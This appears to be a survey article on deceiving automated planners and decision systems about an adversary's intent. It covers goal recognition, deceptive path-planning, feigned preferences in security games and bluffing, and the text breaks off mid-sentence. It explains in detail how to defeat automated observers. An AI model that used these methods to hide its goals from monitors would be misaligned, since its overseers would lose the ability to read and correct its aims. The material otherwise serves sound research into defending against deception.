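# Deceiving automated planning and decision systems about an adversary's intent

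## How automated systems infer an adversary's intent, and how they can be misled

Deceiving an automated system about intent means behaving so that the system wrongly estimates what its opponent wants. Such systems include military planning aids, game-playing programs, trading programs and agents built on large language models. Each chooses its actions partly by predicting someone else's, so an opponent who knows how the prediction works can make it fail. The subject draws on the study of deception in war and on goal recognition, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program uses the actions seen so far to infer which of several possible goals an agent is pursuing.

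Psychologists generally use "deception" to mean fostering a false belief in another mind. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), computer scientists had to widen the term to cover machines that hold no beliefs in the ordinary sense. A machine's "belief" is the set of probabilities it assigns. The observer is the automated system that watches and infers, and the deceiver is the adversary who acts to make the inference wrong.

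### Planners, decision systems and opponent models

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) sets out the standard picture, in which a state of the world is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that change the list. A plan is then a path through a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions.

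A decision system takes in data about a situation and selects or recommends an action; it may or may not contain a planner. Such systems are often described using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which John Boyd devised to describe fighter pilots. *Modelling Strategic Deceptive Planning in Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems* (Benke, Papasimeon and Miller, 2021) builds on earlier work that treats deception as an attempt to influence the opponent's loop.

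If someone else's choices affect the outcome, the system also needs an opponent model, which describes how the adversary chooses its actions. This model can be quite crude. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, a planning aid for US Army ground operations whose opponent model was a set of rules. An officer supplied a sketch of roughly 2 to 20 high-level tasks, and CADET expanded it into a schedule of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop. A rule could attach a likely enemy reaction to each new action, and that reaction triggered a counteraction. For example, if one unit had to pass through another's lines, CADET checked for enemy artillery within range, assumed it would fire on the passing unit, and planned a response.

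Nine field-grade officers graded plans by CADET and by human staffs without knowing which were which. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 on a ten-point scale and the human plans 4.4, and the judges never felt that CADET neglected the enemy. Yet CADET did not look ahead or reason about deception. An enemy who knew the artillery rule could presumably have triggered it with a dummy battery, or avoided triggering it by hiding a real one.

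### Intent and capability

An adversary's intent is what it wants, such as the northern bridge rather than the southern one. Its capability is what it can do, which depends on factors such as the number of its guns or the range of its drones. *Joint Intelligence Principles*, a US military doctrine document, lists intentions and capabilities separately among the things for a commander to understand about an adversary.

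In practice, estimates of an adversary's capabilities affect estimates of its intent. *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of three historical cases that draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, found that intelligence organisations focus on the adversary's military inventory and predict intentions from it. A deceiver who makes the inventory look larger may therefore also change the estimate of intent.

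A deception can also mislead only about capability. *On the power and limitations of Deception in multi-robot adversarial patrolling* (2017) analyses patrols in which some robots are scarecrows, which look like the others but cannot detect an intruder. *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a U.S. Army field manual, describes how a military force can similarly amplify its signatures (the detectable traces it gives off) to look larger than it is, or suppress them to look smaller.

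### Inference over a list of goals

A goal recogniser starts with a model of the environment, an initial state, a finite list of candidate goals and a sequence of observed actions. Its output is a ranking of the candidates or a probability for each. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formulation to language models, and recognisers built on planners use it too. The usual way to get the probabilities is Bayes' rule:

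$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

Here $P(G)$ is the prior, the probability of goal $G$ before any action is seen. $P(O \mid G)$ is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would produce the observed actions $O$. The left-hand side is the posterior, and the denominator makes the posteriors add up to one.

The opponent model supplies the likelihood. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) acknowledges that planning-based methods routinely assume the agent is at least approximately rational. Behaviour close to the lowest-cost plan for a goal therefore counts as evidence for that goal. The best-known example is the cost-based recogniser, which scores each goal by how much the observed actions add to the cost of reaching it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) scores how efficiently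 the observed actions serve each goal, then uses a Boltzmann distribution to turn better scores into higher probabilities. A "temperature" parameter controls how sharply the probabilities favour better scores.

Suppose a program guards two sites, A and B, and starts with equal priors. Its opponent model holds that an adversary bound for B steps towards B with probability 0.8, while one bound for A does so with probability 0.2. The program sees one step towards B:

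$$P(B \mid \text{step}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

Now suppose that an adversary bound for A feigns half the time, and that when it feigns it steps towards B with probability 0.8, exactly as a sincere adversary would. The true probability of such a step from an adversary bound for A is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, and the correct posterior is

$$P(B \mid \text{step}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

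The program got 80% because it used 0.2 instead of the true value, 0.5. The sensor reported the step correctly, and the program's arithmetic had no errors.

More evidence of the same kind increases the program's error. Suppose the adversary decides once, before setting out, whether to feign, and each step is otherwise independent. After five steps towards B, the program's probability for B is 99.9%, but the correct probability is 67%. Further steps cannot raise the correct probability above two thirds, because a feint looks the same as a real approach to B for as long as it lasts. If every adversary bound for A feigned, the steps would carry no information about the destination, and the correct probability would stay at 50%.

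### The points of attack

A deceiver can manipulate any input to this calculation, starting with the list of goals. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) states the usual assumption that the candidate goals are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Pereira's definition likewise requires the true goal to be on the list. If the adversary is heading for a third site, C, the guard program still divides 100% of the probability between A and B, and observing more steps may only make it more confident in the wrong answer. The same thing happens when the observer has ruled out the true goal as beyond the adversary's means, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior of zero. An observer that is misled about the adversary's capabilities can therefore also be misled about its intent.

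The priors matter most when there is little evidence. With a prior of 80% on B, the single step in the example raises the probability of B to 94%; with a prior of 20%, it raises it to 50%. A deceiver can shift the prior beforehand by building up a record, or can learn what the observer already expects and exploit it. Masters and Vered (2021), in *What's the Context?*, a survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, found that equal priors are the default. Fixed equal priors prevent a deceiver from shifting the prior through its history, but they also discard any real information in that history.

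In the worked example, all the error came from the behaviour model, which is probably the weakest part of the standard methods. Masters and Vered identified 20 assumptions that researchers in the field frequently make, many of them unstated. By default, the observer performs "keyhole" recognition, which assumes the adversary is unaware of being watched or unaffected by it. Even research on deception kept this assumption. In 2021, Masters and Vered knew of no deception framework based on goal recognition in which the deceiver faced a suspicious observer.

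A deceiver can also teach a false model of its behaviour to an observer that learns from experience. According to the Army manual, Egypt mobilised its reservists 23 times before it attacked Israel in 1973. Each false alarm made mobilisation without war seem more likely, so Israeli analysts gave little weight to the real mobilisation. A program that re-estimated its likelihoods from past cases would do the same.

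Inferring a goal also depends on the incoming data. Pereira gives a toy example with lettered blocks, where the candidate goals are stacks spelling RED, BED and SAD. Anyone who sees the whole sequence of moves can tell that the goal is RED. If the last move, which puts R on top, is hidden, the goal is no longer obvious, because RED and BED both need E on D. Recognisers commonly allow for missing observations but are less prepared for fabricated ones. Masters and Vered found that the default assumption is that some observations will be missing and those that arrive will be accurate.

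The program also needs a rule for turning its estimate into an action. Suppose it has one guard to send. If the two sites are equally valuable, the guard goes to B whether the estimated chance of an attack there is 80% or 62%, so correcting the estimate would change nothing. The correction matters if losing A would be twice as bad as losing B. At 80%, the expected loss is $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ from leaving A open and 0.8 from leaving B open, so the guard goes to B. At 62%, the expected losses are 0.77 and 0.62, so the guard goes to A. A deceiver therefore only needs to move the estimate past the point where the action changes.

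The default assumption is that the observer processes its observations at least as efficiently as the adversary does. A system with a deadline may not, and a deceiver could multiply the possibilities it has to consider until it must act before it finishes calculating. *Extended Goal Recognition* (Masters, Kirley and Smith, 2021) distinguishes an agent's most probable goal from the goal an observer will most likely believe it has. The deceiver has to predict the goal the observer will infer, taking the observer's mistakes into account.

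Benke and colleagues propose that a deceiver should plan backwards from its goal. It first identifies what the opponent would have to do for the goal to be achievable, then what the opponent would have to believe to do it, and finally which uncertainties or biases would let the deceiver create that belief.

### Showing the false and hiding the true

The standard classification of deceptions comes from the military theorists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley, who defined deception as "the distortion of perceived reality". They held that the only two ways to deceive are simulation, which shows something false, and dissimulation, which hides something true. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) compares simulation to a lie and dissimulation to a lie of omission. *A Taxonomy of Deception in Cyberspace* lists three variants of simulation (mimicking, inventing and decoying)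 and three of dissimulation (masking, repackaging and dazzling). A deceptive strategy typically combines several of these variants.

*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) defines simulation and dissimulation as quantities that a program can compute. Its example is a convoy carrying a VIP to one of five destinations, while an observer waits to learn which one before sending an assassin. Simulation occurs when a false destination looks more likely than the real one, and its size is the difference between their probabilities. If it works, the assassin goes to the wrong place. The measure of dissimulation is Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is largest when all the destinations look equally likely. If dissimulation works, the observer does not know where to send the assassin but may still guess correctly.

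In the two-site example, when an adversary heading for A steps towards B, it produces a simulation of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.72. An observer that knows about the feints assigns B a probability of only 62%, which leaves the entropy at 0.96 bits, almost the maximum. Feints therefore help conceal the adversary's target even from an observer that allows for them, and this also benefits an adversary that is really heading for B.

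Military writers classify deceptions by their effect on the enemy's uncertainty. Ambiguity-increasing deception, as the Army manual calls it, presents several plausible courses of action to delay or paralyze the enemy or scatter its forces. Ambiguity-decreasing deception reinforces a wrong belief until the enemy is "especially certain and very wrong". The manual says this second type is harder to plan because it requires detailed knowledge of how the enemy processes information. War on the Rocks credits the distinction to Daniel and Herbig, who called the two types A-type and M-type (for "misleading").

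Both simulation and dissimulation can raise or lower an enemy's uncertainty. For example, staging five false attacks at once is simulation that raises it, and hiding the one sign that contradicts what the enemy already expects is dissimulation that lowers it. The manual recommends ambiguity-increasing deception against indecisive commanders and ambiguity-decreasing deception against bold ones. For a machine, the choice depends on its decision rule. A program that waits for 90% certainty can be delayed by added ambiguity, while one that acts on whichever goal currently seems most likely can be misdirected toward a false one.

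### Deceptive behaviour and altered images

Separate research covers altered images, such as photographs with small pixel changes that make a classifier assign the wrong label. These attacks corrupt the step from raw data to observation. Deceptive behaviour can leave that step intact. If the adversary feints towards B, even a perfect classifier would correctly report movement towards B, and the system could still infer the wrong purpose from it.

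Masters and Vered make a similar distinction. They found researchers using "noise" to mean both observations of events that never happened and inefficient behaviour that did happen, and they warn that a designer who has dealt with one may think the system handles both. Physical decoys fit both categories, because a dummy tank misleads the classifier about what is there, which in turn misleads the planner about what the tank's owner can do and intends to do.

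The Army manual treats enemy sensors as a channel to a human decision-maker and not normally as the target of deception. A system that acts on its own estimate removes that person, and how much of the older deception practice still works against it is largely an empirical question. Mathematical theory can prove what a deceiver gains against a specified observer, but not whether real systems resemble that observer. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because the experimenter knows the adversary's true goal, though they usually use small artificial worlds. Markets and wars involve real adversaries and real stakes, but their records are incomplete, and it is often hard to separate a program's mistakes from those of the people around it. Wargame trials test a working system against live opponents under controlled conditions, although there are few repetitions and the players risk nothing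 by losing. Examples include the trials of RAID, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2004 to predict enemy actions during battle.

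## Theory: how a plan can hide its goal

Much of the mathematics of hiding a goal concerns cost-based recognisers, which rank possible goals by how efficiently the observed actions achieve them. Because the scoring rule is explicit, a deceiver can calculate what the recogniser will infer at each point in a plan and choose a plan accordingly.

### The cost-based recogniser

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, published the standard version in 2010. For each candidate goal $G$, a planner solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ and includes the observed actions $O$, and the cheapest plan that reaches $G$ without including them. The recogniser then takes the difference between the two costs:

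$$\Delta(G,O) = c(G,O) - c(G,\bar{O})$$

A large difference means that an agent with goal $G$ would have gone out of its way to do what it did. A negative difference means that avoiding the observed actions would have cost it more. A Boltzmann distribution turns the difference into a likelihood, which goes into Bayes' rule with the priors:

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta(G,O)}}$$

The positive constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the recogniser penalises inefficiency.

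In Ramírez and Geffner's example, an agent walks across an 11 by 11 grid with six possible destinations. A straight move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length $\sqrt{2}$. After six moves, the shortest path to destination A that fits the observed moves has length 11.2, and the shortest that does not fit them has length 8.1. The difference is about 3.2 for A but only 0.8 for destination C. With $\beta = 1$ the likelihoods are 0.04 and 0.30, so C is more than seven times as probable as A. The agent was actually going to E, which became the clear favourite only after step 11, even though the agent was taking an inefficient route and not trying to deceive anyone.

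For navigation, the recogniser needs much less information than this. Masters and Sardina, in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, first replaced the awkward second term, the cost of avoiding the observations, with the cost of the cheapest route overall. The two are equal unless every cheapest route to the goal passes through the observations. They then noticed that the cost of the journey so far is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels when the recogniser compares goals. Each goal $g$ is left with the score

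$$d(n,g) - d(s,g)$$

where $s$ is the start, $n$ is the agent's current position and $d$ is the cost of the cheapest route between two points. The goal with the lowest score ranks as the most likely.

This ranking can differ from the original only when the observed route is optimal for more than one goal and at least one of those goals has no other optimal route. Even then, the difference may be small. In a test of this situation with three goals, the original formula gave 34.2% to one goal and 32.9% to each of the others, while the short formula gave all three 33.3%.

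With this simplification, the agent's route does not affect the ranking. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, describe a traveller who criss-crosses an airport terminal to buy a paper and get coffee. An observer who knows which entrance the traveller used can rank the boarding gates from a single sighting, and the order will be the same as if they had followed the traveller throughout. The airport, or a deceiver with the floor plan and the list of gates, could compute the ranking for every location in advance.

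### How far a deception lasts

Masters and Sardina used this recogniser to define deception at each step of a path. A step is truthful if the observer gives the real goal a higher probability than any other goal. Otherwise it is deceptive, even if the real goal ties for the highest probability. With equal priors, every path is therefore deceptive at its start, and it becomes truthful at the end, when the observer sees the agent stop. The final deceptive step is called the last deceptive point, and after it the real goal remains the most probable. A path is strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if some earlier steps are truthful.

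Counting steps is a poor way to compare last deceptive points. Suppose one path stops deceiving at step 312 with 200 steps left, and another stops at step 203 with 10 steps left. The first deceives for longer, but the second gets the deceiver much closer to its goal before the observer catches on. Masters and Sardina therefore measure path completion, the amount of useful progress made by the time the agent reaches a position $n$:

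$$\text{completion}(n) = d(s,g) - d(n,g)$$

Circling a decoy goal prolongs the deception without adding to completion.

### The radius where deception fails

Close enough to the real goal, no route can keep this recogniser deceived. Let $a$ be the cost from the start to the real goal, $b$ the cost from the start to a decoy, and $c$ the cost between the real goal and the decoy. Now take a point on the cheapest route between the two goals, at cost $r$ from the real one and therefore $c - r$ from the decoy. The two goals tie at this point if their scores are equal:

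$$r - a = (c - r) - b \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{c + a - b}{2}$$

Every position closer to the real goal than $r$ is truthful with respect to this decoy. A position at cost $x$ from the real goal must be at least $c - x$ from the decoy, since no path between the two goals costs less than $c$. The real goal scores $x - a$ and the decoy scores at least $c - x - b$, so the real goal leads whenever $x < r$. This argument requires travel to cost the same in both directions. If there are several decoys, the deceiver can use whichever gives the smallest radius, so the formula takes the minimum over all of them. On a grid there may be no square exactly at the tie, in which case the formula gives a lower bound on the true radius.

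Suppose both goals are 10 from the start and 8 apart. The radius is $(8 + 10 - 10)/2 = 4$, so deception can last for at most 6 of the 10 units of progress. Other positions for the decoy give very different results, with the real goal still 10 from the start:

| Start to decoy | Real goal to decoy | Radius | Deceptive progress (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
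| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 14 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 18 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

In the third row, the decoy is in the opposite direction, so the deceiver cannot make progress without revealing its goal. In the last three rows, the goals are 8 apart. If the decoy is on the way to the real goal, deception ends at the decoy, but if it is directly beyond the real goal, the two stay tied until the deceiver stops. A good decoy is therefore close to the real goal, and preferably beyond it.

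The formula also assumes equal priors. In a recogniser whose probabilities fall exponentially with cost, unequal priors add $\ln(\rho)/2\beta$ to the radius, where $\rho$ is the real goal's prior divided by the decoy's. With $\beta = 1$ and priors of 20% for the real goal and 80% for the decoy, the radius of 4 shrinks to 3.3. With $\beta = 0.1$ it disappears, because a low $\beta$ gives inefficient routes more probability, so the route is weak evidence of the goal and the result depends mostly on the priors.

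### Four deceptive routes

Masters and Sardina propose four ways to plan a path that stays deceptive as far as the radius allows. All four pass through a turning point on the optimal route between the decoy and the real goal, one radius short of the real goal. The fifth row of the table shows how they differ. On open ground, an honest path is 10 units long, and the turning point is 2 units from the real goal.

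The simplest strategy is to go to the decoy first and then to the real goal, a path of $14 + 8 = 22$ units. Masters and Sardina point out that a person would realise the decoy was false as soon as the deceiver passed it without stopping. The recogniser, however, uses only the deceiver's current position, so it does not favour the real goal until the deceiver has covered 6 of the 8 units from the decoy to the real goal.

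A shorter path goes straight to the turning point and then to the real goal, with a total length of about 12.6. This path is only weakly deceptive. Halfway to the turning point, the deceiver has come 5.1 closer to the real goal and 4.6 closer to the decoy, so the real goal already looks more likely.

The third strategy takes the same approach but biases the route search. Whenever a position seems closer to the real goal than to the decoy, the planner raises that position's estimated cost, which pushes the path towards the decoy's side. This makes truthful steps less likely but does not rule them out.

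In the fourth strategy, the planner excludes every truthful position from the search until it reaches the turning point, then takes the shortest path that remains. In the example, this path curves slightly around the forbidden area and is about 12.7 long, only 0.1 longer than the straight version. A planner can therefore find a fully deceptive path by solving an ordinary shortest-path problem with some positions removed, without adding loops or random detours. In tests on game maps, such paths were also only a little longer than the direct ones.

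### Uncertain environments

These results assume a static map on which every move succeeds, but a drone in gusty wind may not end up where it steers. Researchers model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which an action can lead to any of several states, each with a given probability. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* extends goal recognition to this setting by replacing the list of goals with a list of reward functions, each describing what the agent might be trying to obtain. The deceiver tries to hide which reward function is its own.

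The method compares the values of actions. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent can expect under reward function $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. The recogniser adds up how much value the agent has given up at each step compared with the best available action:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_{(s,a)} \left( Q_i(s,a) - \max_{a'} Q_i(s,a') \right)$$

If every action was the best one for reward function $i$, the sum $\Delta_i$ is zero. Otherwise it is negative, and the probability of that function falls in proportion to $e^{\Delta_i}$. When moves always succeed and future rewards are not discounted, $-\Delta_i$ equals the cost of the agent's best route via the observations minus the cost of its best route overall. This difference is Masters and Sardina's first simplification. When outcomes are uncertain, the sum measures only how good the agent's choices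 were, so a gust that blows the drone off course does not count as evidence about its goal.

One of the paper's two deceptive agents, the ambiguity agent, considers only actions that make progress under its real reward function and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain about its goal, as measured by entropy. Suppose one action is ideal for the real goal but gives up 2 units of value under the decoy's reward function, while another gives up 0.5 under both. With equal priors, the first action raises the observer's probability for the real goal to 88% and the second leaves it at 50%, so the agent picks the second. As it travels, the agent stops considering decoys that its actions have made implausible. Without this pruning, it tends to zigzag, trying to keep every destination equally likely.

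The irrationality agent balances its real reward against a measure of how badly its behaviour fits every candidate reward function. A weight of zero makes it honest, while higher weights make it act in ways that suit none of the goals and lengthen its paths. A deceiver could instead optimise against a model of the observer, but its behaviour would be optimal only if the model matched the observer's reasoning, which the paper describes as unlikely. Both agents therefore use only the action values and the list of candidate reward functions.

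The hidden goal can also be how a group divides its members among several sites. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) considers a swarm that must send certain fractions of its members to different sites while an adversary tries to infer those fractions. The adversary expects efficient routes with some randomness, and an inefficiency parameter sets how much. The swarm can either exaggerate its movement towards a false allocation or keep several allocations plausible, and a constraint ensures that it still reaches the intended one.

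### Observers that act on what they infer

So far the observer has only watched, but in practice it usually wants to act on its estimate. The last deceptive point may then be the wrong thing to maximise. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer that can change the map, for example by placing an obstacle. The observer chooses the intervention that it expects to hinder the agent most, given its current probabilities for the agent's possible goals.

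Suppose sites A and B are each 10 units from the start and the observer can block one road. Blocking the road to A lengthens the trip there to 20 units, and blocking the road to B lengthens that trip to 16. If the observer thinks A is the goal with probability $p$, it expects the adversary to travel $10 + 10p$ units if it blocks A's road and $16 - 6p$ if it blocks B's. It therefore blocks A's road whenever $p$ is above 37.5%.

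An adversary bound for A gains nothing from a tie at 50%, although Masters and Sardina would count that as deceptive. It has to push the observer's probability for A below 37.5%. An adversary bound for B has an easier task. After a truthful step that leaves B at 60% and A at 40%, the observer still blocks the road to A.

Suttle and colleagues turn this reasoning into two objectives. The "observer value of belief" is the highest expected cost the observer can impose given its probabilities. Minimising it makes the observer's information as useless as possible, which in the example means holding $p$ at 37.5%. The "agent value of belief" is the cost the chosen intervention would actually impose on the agent, given its real goal. Minimising it steers the observer towards a harmless intervention. Both objectives ignore goals the observer cannot obstruct, whereas methods designed for passive observers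 sometimes sent the agent on pointless detours towards them.

Timing also matters. Suttle and colleagues define a "critical deception window", when the observer's estimate and the cost of an intervention are both most sensitive. In one small grid, the window ran from step 1 to step 5, and their paths beat the passive-observer methods throughout it. In another, it ran from step 19 to step 30, and an older ambiguity method did better after step 26. Outside the windows, the results were mixed. The observer in these tests intervened only once and did not suspect deception, so the advantage may not hold against an observer that probes or waits.

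### Changing the assumptions about the observer

The standard recogniser assumes that agents act efficiently, and it handles those that don't badly. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, give the example of an agent that sets off towards one goal and then walks in a circle. The loop wastes effort whatever the goal, so it should lower the observer's confidence, but with $\beta = 1$ it raises the leading goal's probability from 96.9% to 98.4%. With $\beta = 0.1$, nine loops raise it from 42% to 48%.

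Their revised formula lowers the recogniser's confidence as the behaviour becomes less efficient but leaves the ranking of the goals unchanged. The last deceptive point and the radius depend only on the ranking, so neither changes. The revision does affect how strongly the observer favours a false goal, and therefore any decision that requires a certain level of confidence. Low confidence could also serve as a warning of deception, though some routes would trigger it more easily than others. In the open-ground example, the path via the decoy has wasted 12 units by the turning point, whichever goal the observer considers, while the pruned path has wasted only 2.7. The path via the decoy also looks perfectly efficient until it leaves the decoy, so the warning would come late.

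The observer's list of possible goals matters more. If the real goal is missing from the list, no step is truthful and the radius is undefined. Deception about the destination is impossible if the list contains only the real goal. Chen and colleagues note that their swarm can deceive only because the adversary knows a set of possible allocations but not which one is true. Adding a candidate to the list can shrink the radius but never enlarge it, so a deceiver benefits from getting the observer to consider a false site just beyond the real one. The deceiver also has to know what is on the list, since a detour towards a site the observer never considered may achieve nothing.

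The results are most fragile when the observer expects deception. Masters and Sardina describe their observer as naive, and consider this reasonable for a first or only encounter. In the earlier case, where both goals are 10 from the start and 8 apart, a straight path across open ground to the turning point keeps the two goals tied all the way, for 6 units of progress. But if the observer knows that adversaries bound for the decoy have nothing to hide and go straight there, only an adversary bound for the real goal would take the ambiguous path, so its first few steps reveal the goal.

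The longer path via the decoy hides the real goal better because, as far as the decoy, it is identical to an honest trip there. It stops hiding the goal when the deceiver passes the decoy without stopping, after only 2 units of progress towards the real goal. To hide the goal for longer, the deceiver needs the observer to believe that adversaries with other goals might take the same route.

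## Theory: feigned preferences, bluffs and what equilibrium play protects

Path-planning models usually fix the observer's reasoning in advance and let the deceiver plan around it. In game-theoretic models, both sides choose how to act. The observer knows that its adversary may be pretending, and the adversary knows that the observer knows this. The adversary hides its type, meaning its private preferences or strength.

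### Teaching a defender false preferences

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it before responding. The leader in a security game is a defender with too few guards to cover its targets, so it moves the guards around at random. The follower is an attacker who knows from long observation how often each target has a guard, but not where the guards are today. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, note that models of this kind underlie scheduling systems at Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service.

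Suppose a defender has one guard, who covers target 1 with probability $p$ and target 2 the rest of the time. A successful attack gains the attacker 3 at target 1 and 1 at target 2. The defender loses 1 at target 1 and 3 at target 2. If the attack fails, neither side gains or loses anything. The attacker expects $3(1-p)$ from target 1 and $p$ from target 2, so it prefers target 1 as long as $p$ is below 3/4. The defender would much rather lose target 1, so it raises $p$ as far as it can without driving the attacker to target 2. The attacker is indifferent at $p = 3/4$, so the defender keeps $p$ slightly below that to ensure that the attack is on target 1. The attacker then gains about 0.75 on average and the defender loses about 0.25.

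This calculation requires the attacker's values, which the defender may not know. Several algorithms learn them by trial. The defender commits to one value of $p$ after another, sees which target the attacker picks each time, and narrows down the point at which the attacker switches targets. An attacker can defeat this by switching at a different point. If it acts as though target 1 were worth 1 and target 2 were worth 3, it attacks target 2 whenever $p$ is above 1/4, and the defender concludes that $p = 1/4$ is its best choice. At that point, an attacker with the feigned values would gain equally from either target. The real attacker picks target 1 and gains $3 \times 0.75 = 2.25$, three times what it would gain by acting on its true values. The defender's loss also triples, to 0.75.

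The feigned values, 1 and 3, equal the defender's own losses. An attacker who held them would gain what the defender lost, which would make the game zero-sum. The defender's best commitment in a zero-sum game is its maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. The defender could have calculated $p = 1/4$ from its own losses without watching the attacker.

Gan, Guo and colleagues proved that this is the general pattern in security games. There is always an optimal lie that leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy protects every target some of the time but none all of the time, every optimal lie leads to it, and feigning the zero-sum preferences is one such lie. The example shows why. With $p = 1/4$ the defender can hold its expected loss to 0.75 against any attacker, so it will never choose a commitment that it expects to do worse. A lie that ends in an attack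 on target 1 must therefore leave $1-p$ at 0.75 or less, which limits the attacker's expected payoff to 2.25. The same reasoning limits it to 0.25 at target 2.

The lie thus removes everything the defender hoped to gain by learning, but nothing more. Watching for longer would not expose it, because the attacker keeps acting on the feigned values after the defender has settled on a strategy, exactly as an attacker who really held them would. Game theorists call a situation like this, in which the players understand the game differently, a hypergame.

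### Making the lie unprofitable

The deceptive attacker profits from the tie at $p = 1/4$ because it can attack target 1 without revealing the deception. If the defender instead responds to the values 1 and 3 with $p = 0.26$, an attacker who really held those values would strictly prefer target 2, so the deceiver must attack target 2 as well to keep up the pretence. This gives it only 0.26, compared with 0.75 from being honest. However, the defender then loses 0.78 instead of 0.75 to an attacker who really holds those values.

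*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu et al., 2019) gives an example where the same trick requires an even smaller sacrifice. A ranger protects two conservation areas from a poacher whose preferences change with black-market prices. Steering one type of poacher towards the other area lowers the ranger's payoff by 0.005 when that type is sincere, but it removes the other type's reason to imitate it. The ranger's average payoff over the two equally likely types is 0.2475, compared with 0 from the best single patrol schedule for both.

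The defender must accept much larger losses to discourage other lies. In the guard example, the attacker with values 3 and 1 could claim to value both targets at 1. The defender would then choose $p = 1/2$, and the attacker would hit target 1, gaining 1.5 while the defender lost 0.5. If the defender steered every attacker who made this claim to target 2, it would lose 1.5 whenever the claim was sincere. It does slightly better by steering at random, to target 1 with probability 0.25 and to target 2 with probability 0.75. The liar then gains $0.25 \times 1.5 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ on average, no more than it would by being honest, while the defender loses an average of 1.25 to a sincere attacker. Compared with tolerating the lie, the defender loses 0.25 less to each would-be liar and 0.75 more to each sincere attacker. Discouraging the lie is therefore worthwhile only if would-be liars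 make up more than three quarters of these attackers.

With many possible types, the defender has to weigh all these trade-offs together. Gan, Xu and colleagues proved that in leader-follower games generally, finding even a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method almost certainly does not exist. With $N$ types, a fast method can guarantee at most roughly $1/N$ of the best achievable payoff. If the defender randomises as above and also requires that honesty be every type's best choice, a linear program can quickly find the best such policy. For security games, Gan, Guo and colleagues give a fast algorithm that maximises the worst-case fraction the defender keeps of the payoff it would get against an honest attacker.

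Both groups also tested how much a defender loses by ignoring deception. Gan, Guo and colleagues found that the defender lost very little in randomly generated security games. When they added a zero-sum attacker, who wants to do as much damage as possible, to the list of possible types, the loss became large, and the optimal policy sometimes recovered nearly all of it. Gan, Xu and colleagues found similarly small losses in random leader-follower games, where a follower's lie sometimes helps the leader. The larger losses are probably the better guide, because real adversaries are not randomly generated and few defenders could rule out a zero-sum attacker.

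All these results assume that the attacker never drops its pretence. If it can, the defender's loss is no longer limited to 0.75. Suppose an attacker whose real values are 1 and 3 feigns 3 and 1, so that the defender moves to $p = 3/4$. While it pretends, it attacks target 1 and gains 0.25 a round, compared with 0.75 for honesty. When it finally attacks target 2, it gains 2.25 and the defender loses the same amount. One such attack makes up for what the attacker gave up in three rounds of pretence. Only a defender that stays at $p = 1/4$ throughout can be sure of an average loss of no more than 0.75.

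### Feigned strength

A poker player who bets on a weak hand feigns strength, and a simplified version of the game shows how much this can earn. Two players compete for a pot of 1. The bettor's hand is either unbeatable or worthless, with equal probability, and the other player's hand beats only the worthless one. The bettor may bet 1, and the other player must then fold or match the bet. If there is no bet, the stronger hand wins the pot.

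Let $b$ be the fraction of bets that are bluffs. Calling wins 2 against a bluff and loses 1 against a strong hand, so the caller is indifferent when

$$2b - (1-b) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Let $c$ be the fraction of bets that the caller calls. A bluff wins 1 if the caller folds and loses 1 if it calls, so the bettor is indifferent about bluffing when

$$(1-c) - c = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

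At equilibrium, the bettor bets all its strong hands and half its weak ones, so one third of its bets are bluffs. The caller calls half the time.

Before the bet, the caller gives the bettor a 50% chance of holding the strong hand. Afterwards it correctly raises this to 67%. Whenever the bettor is bluffing, the caller's estimate has moved away from the truth, and half the time it folds the winning hand. Yet it knows exactly how often the bettor bluffs and has made no mistake in its reasoning. Equilibrium play does not prevent false beliefs; it limits what they earn. The bettor's average winnings per hand are as follows:

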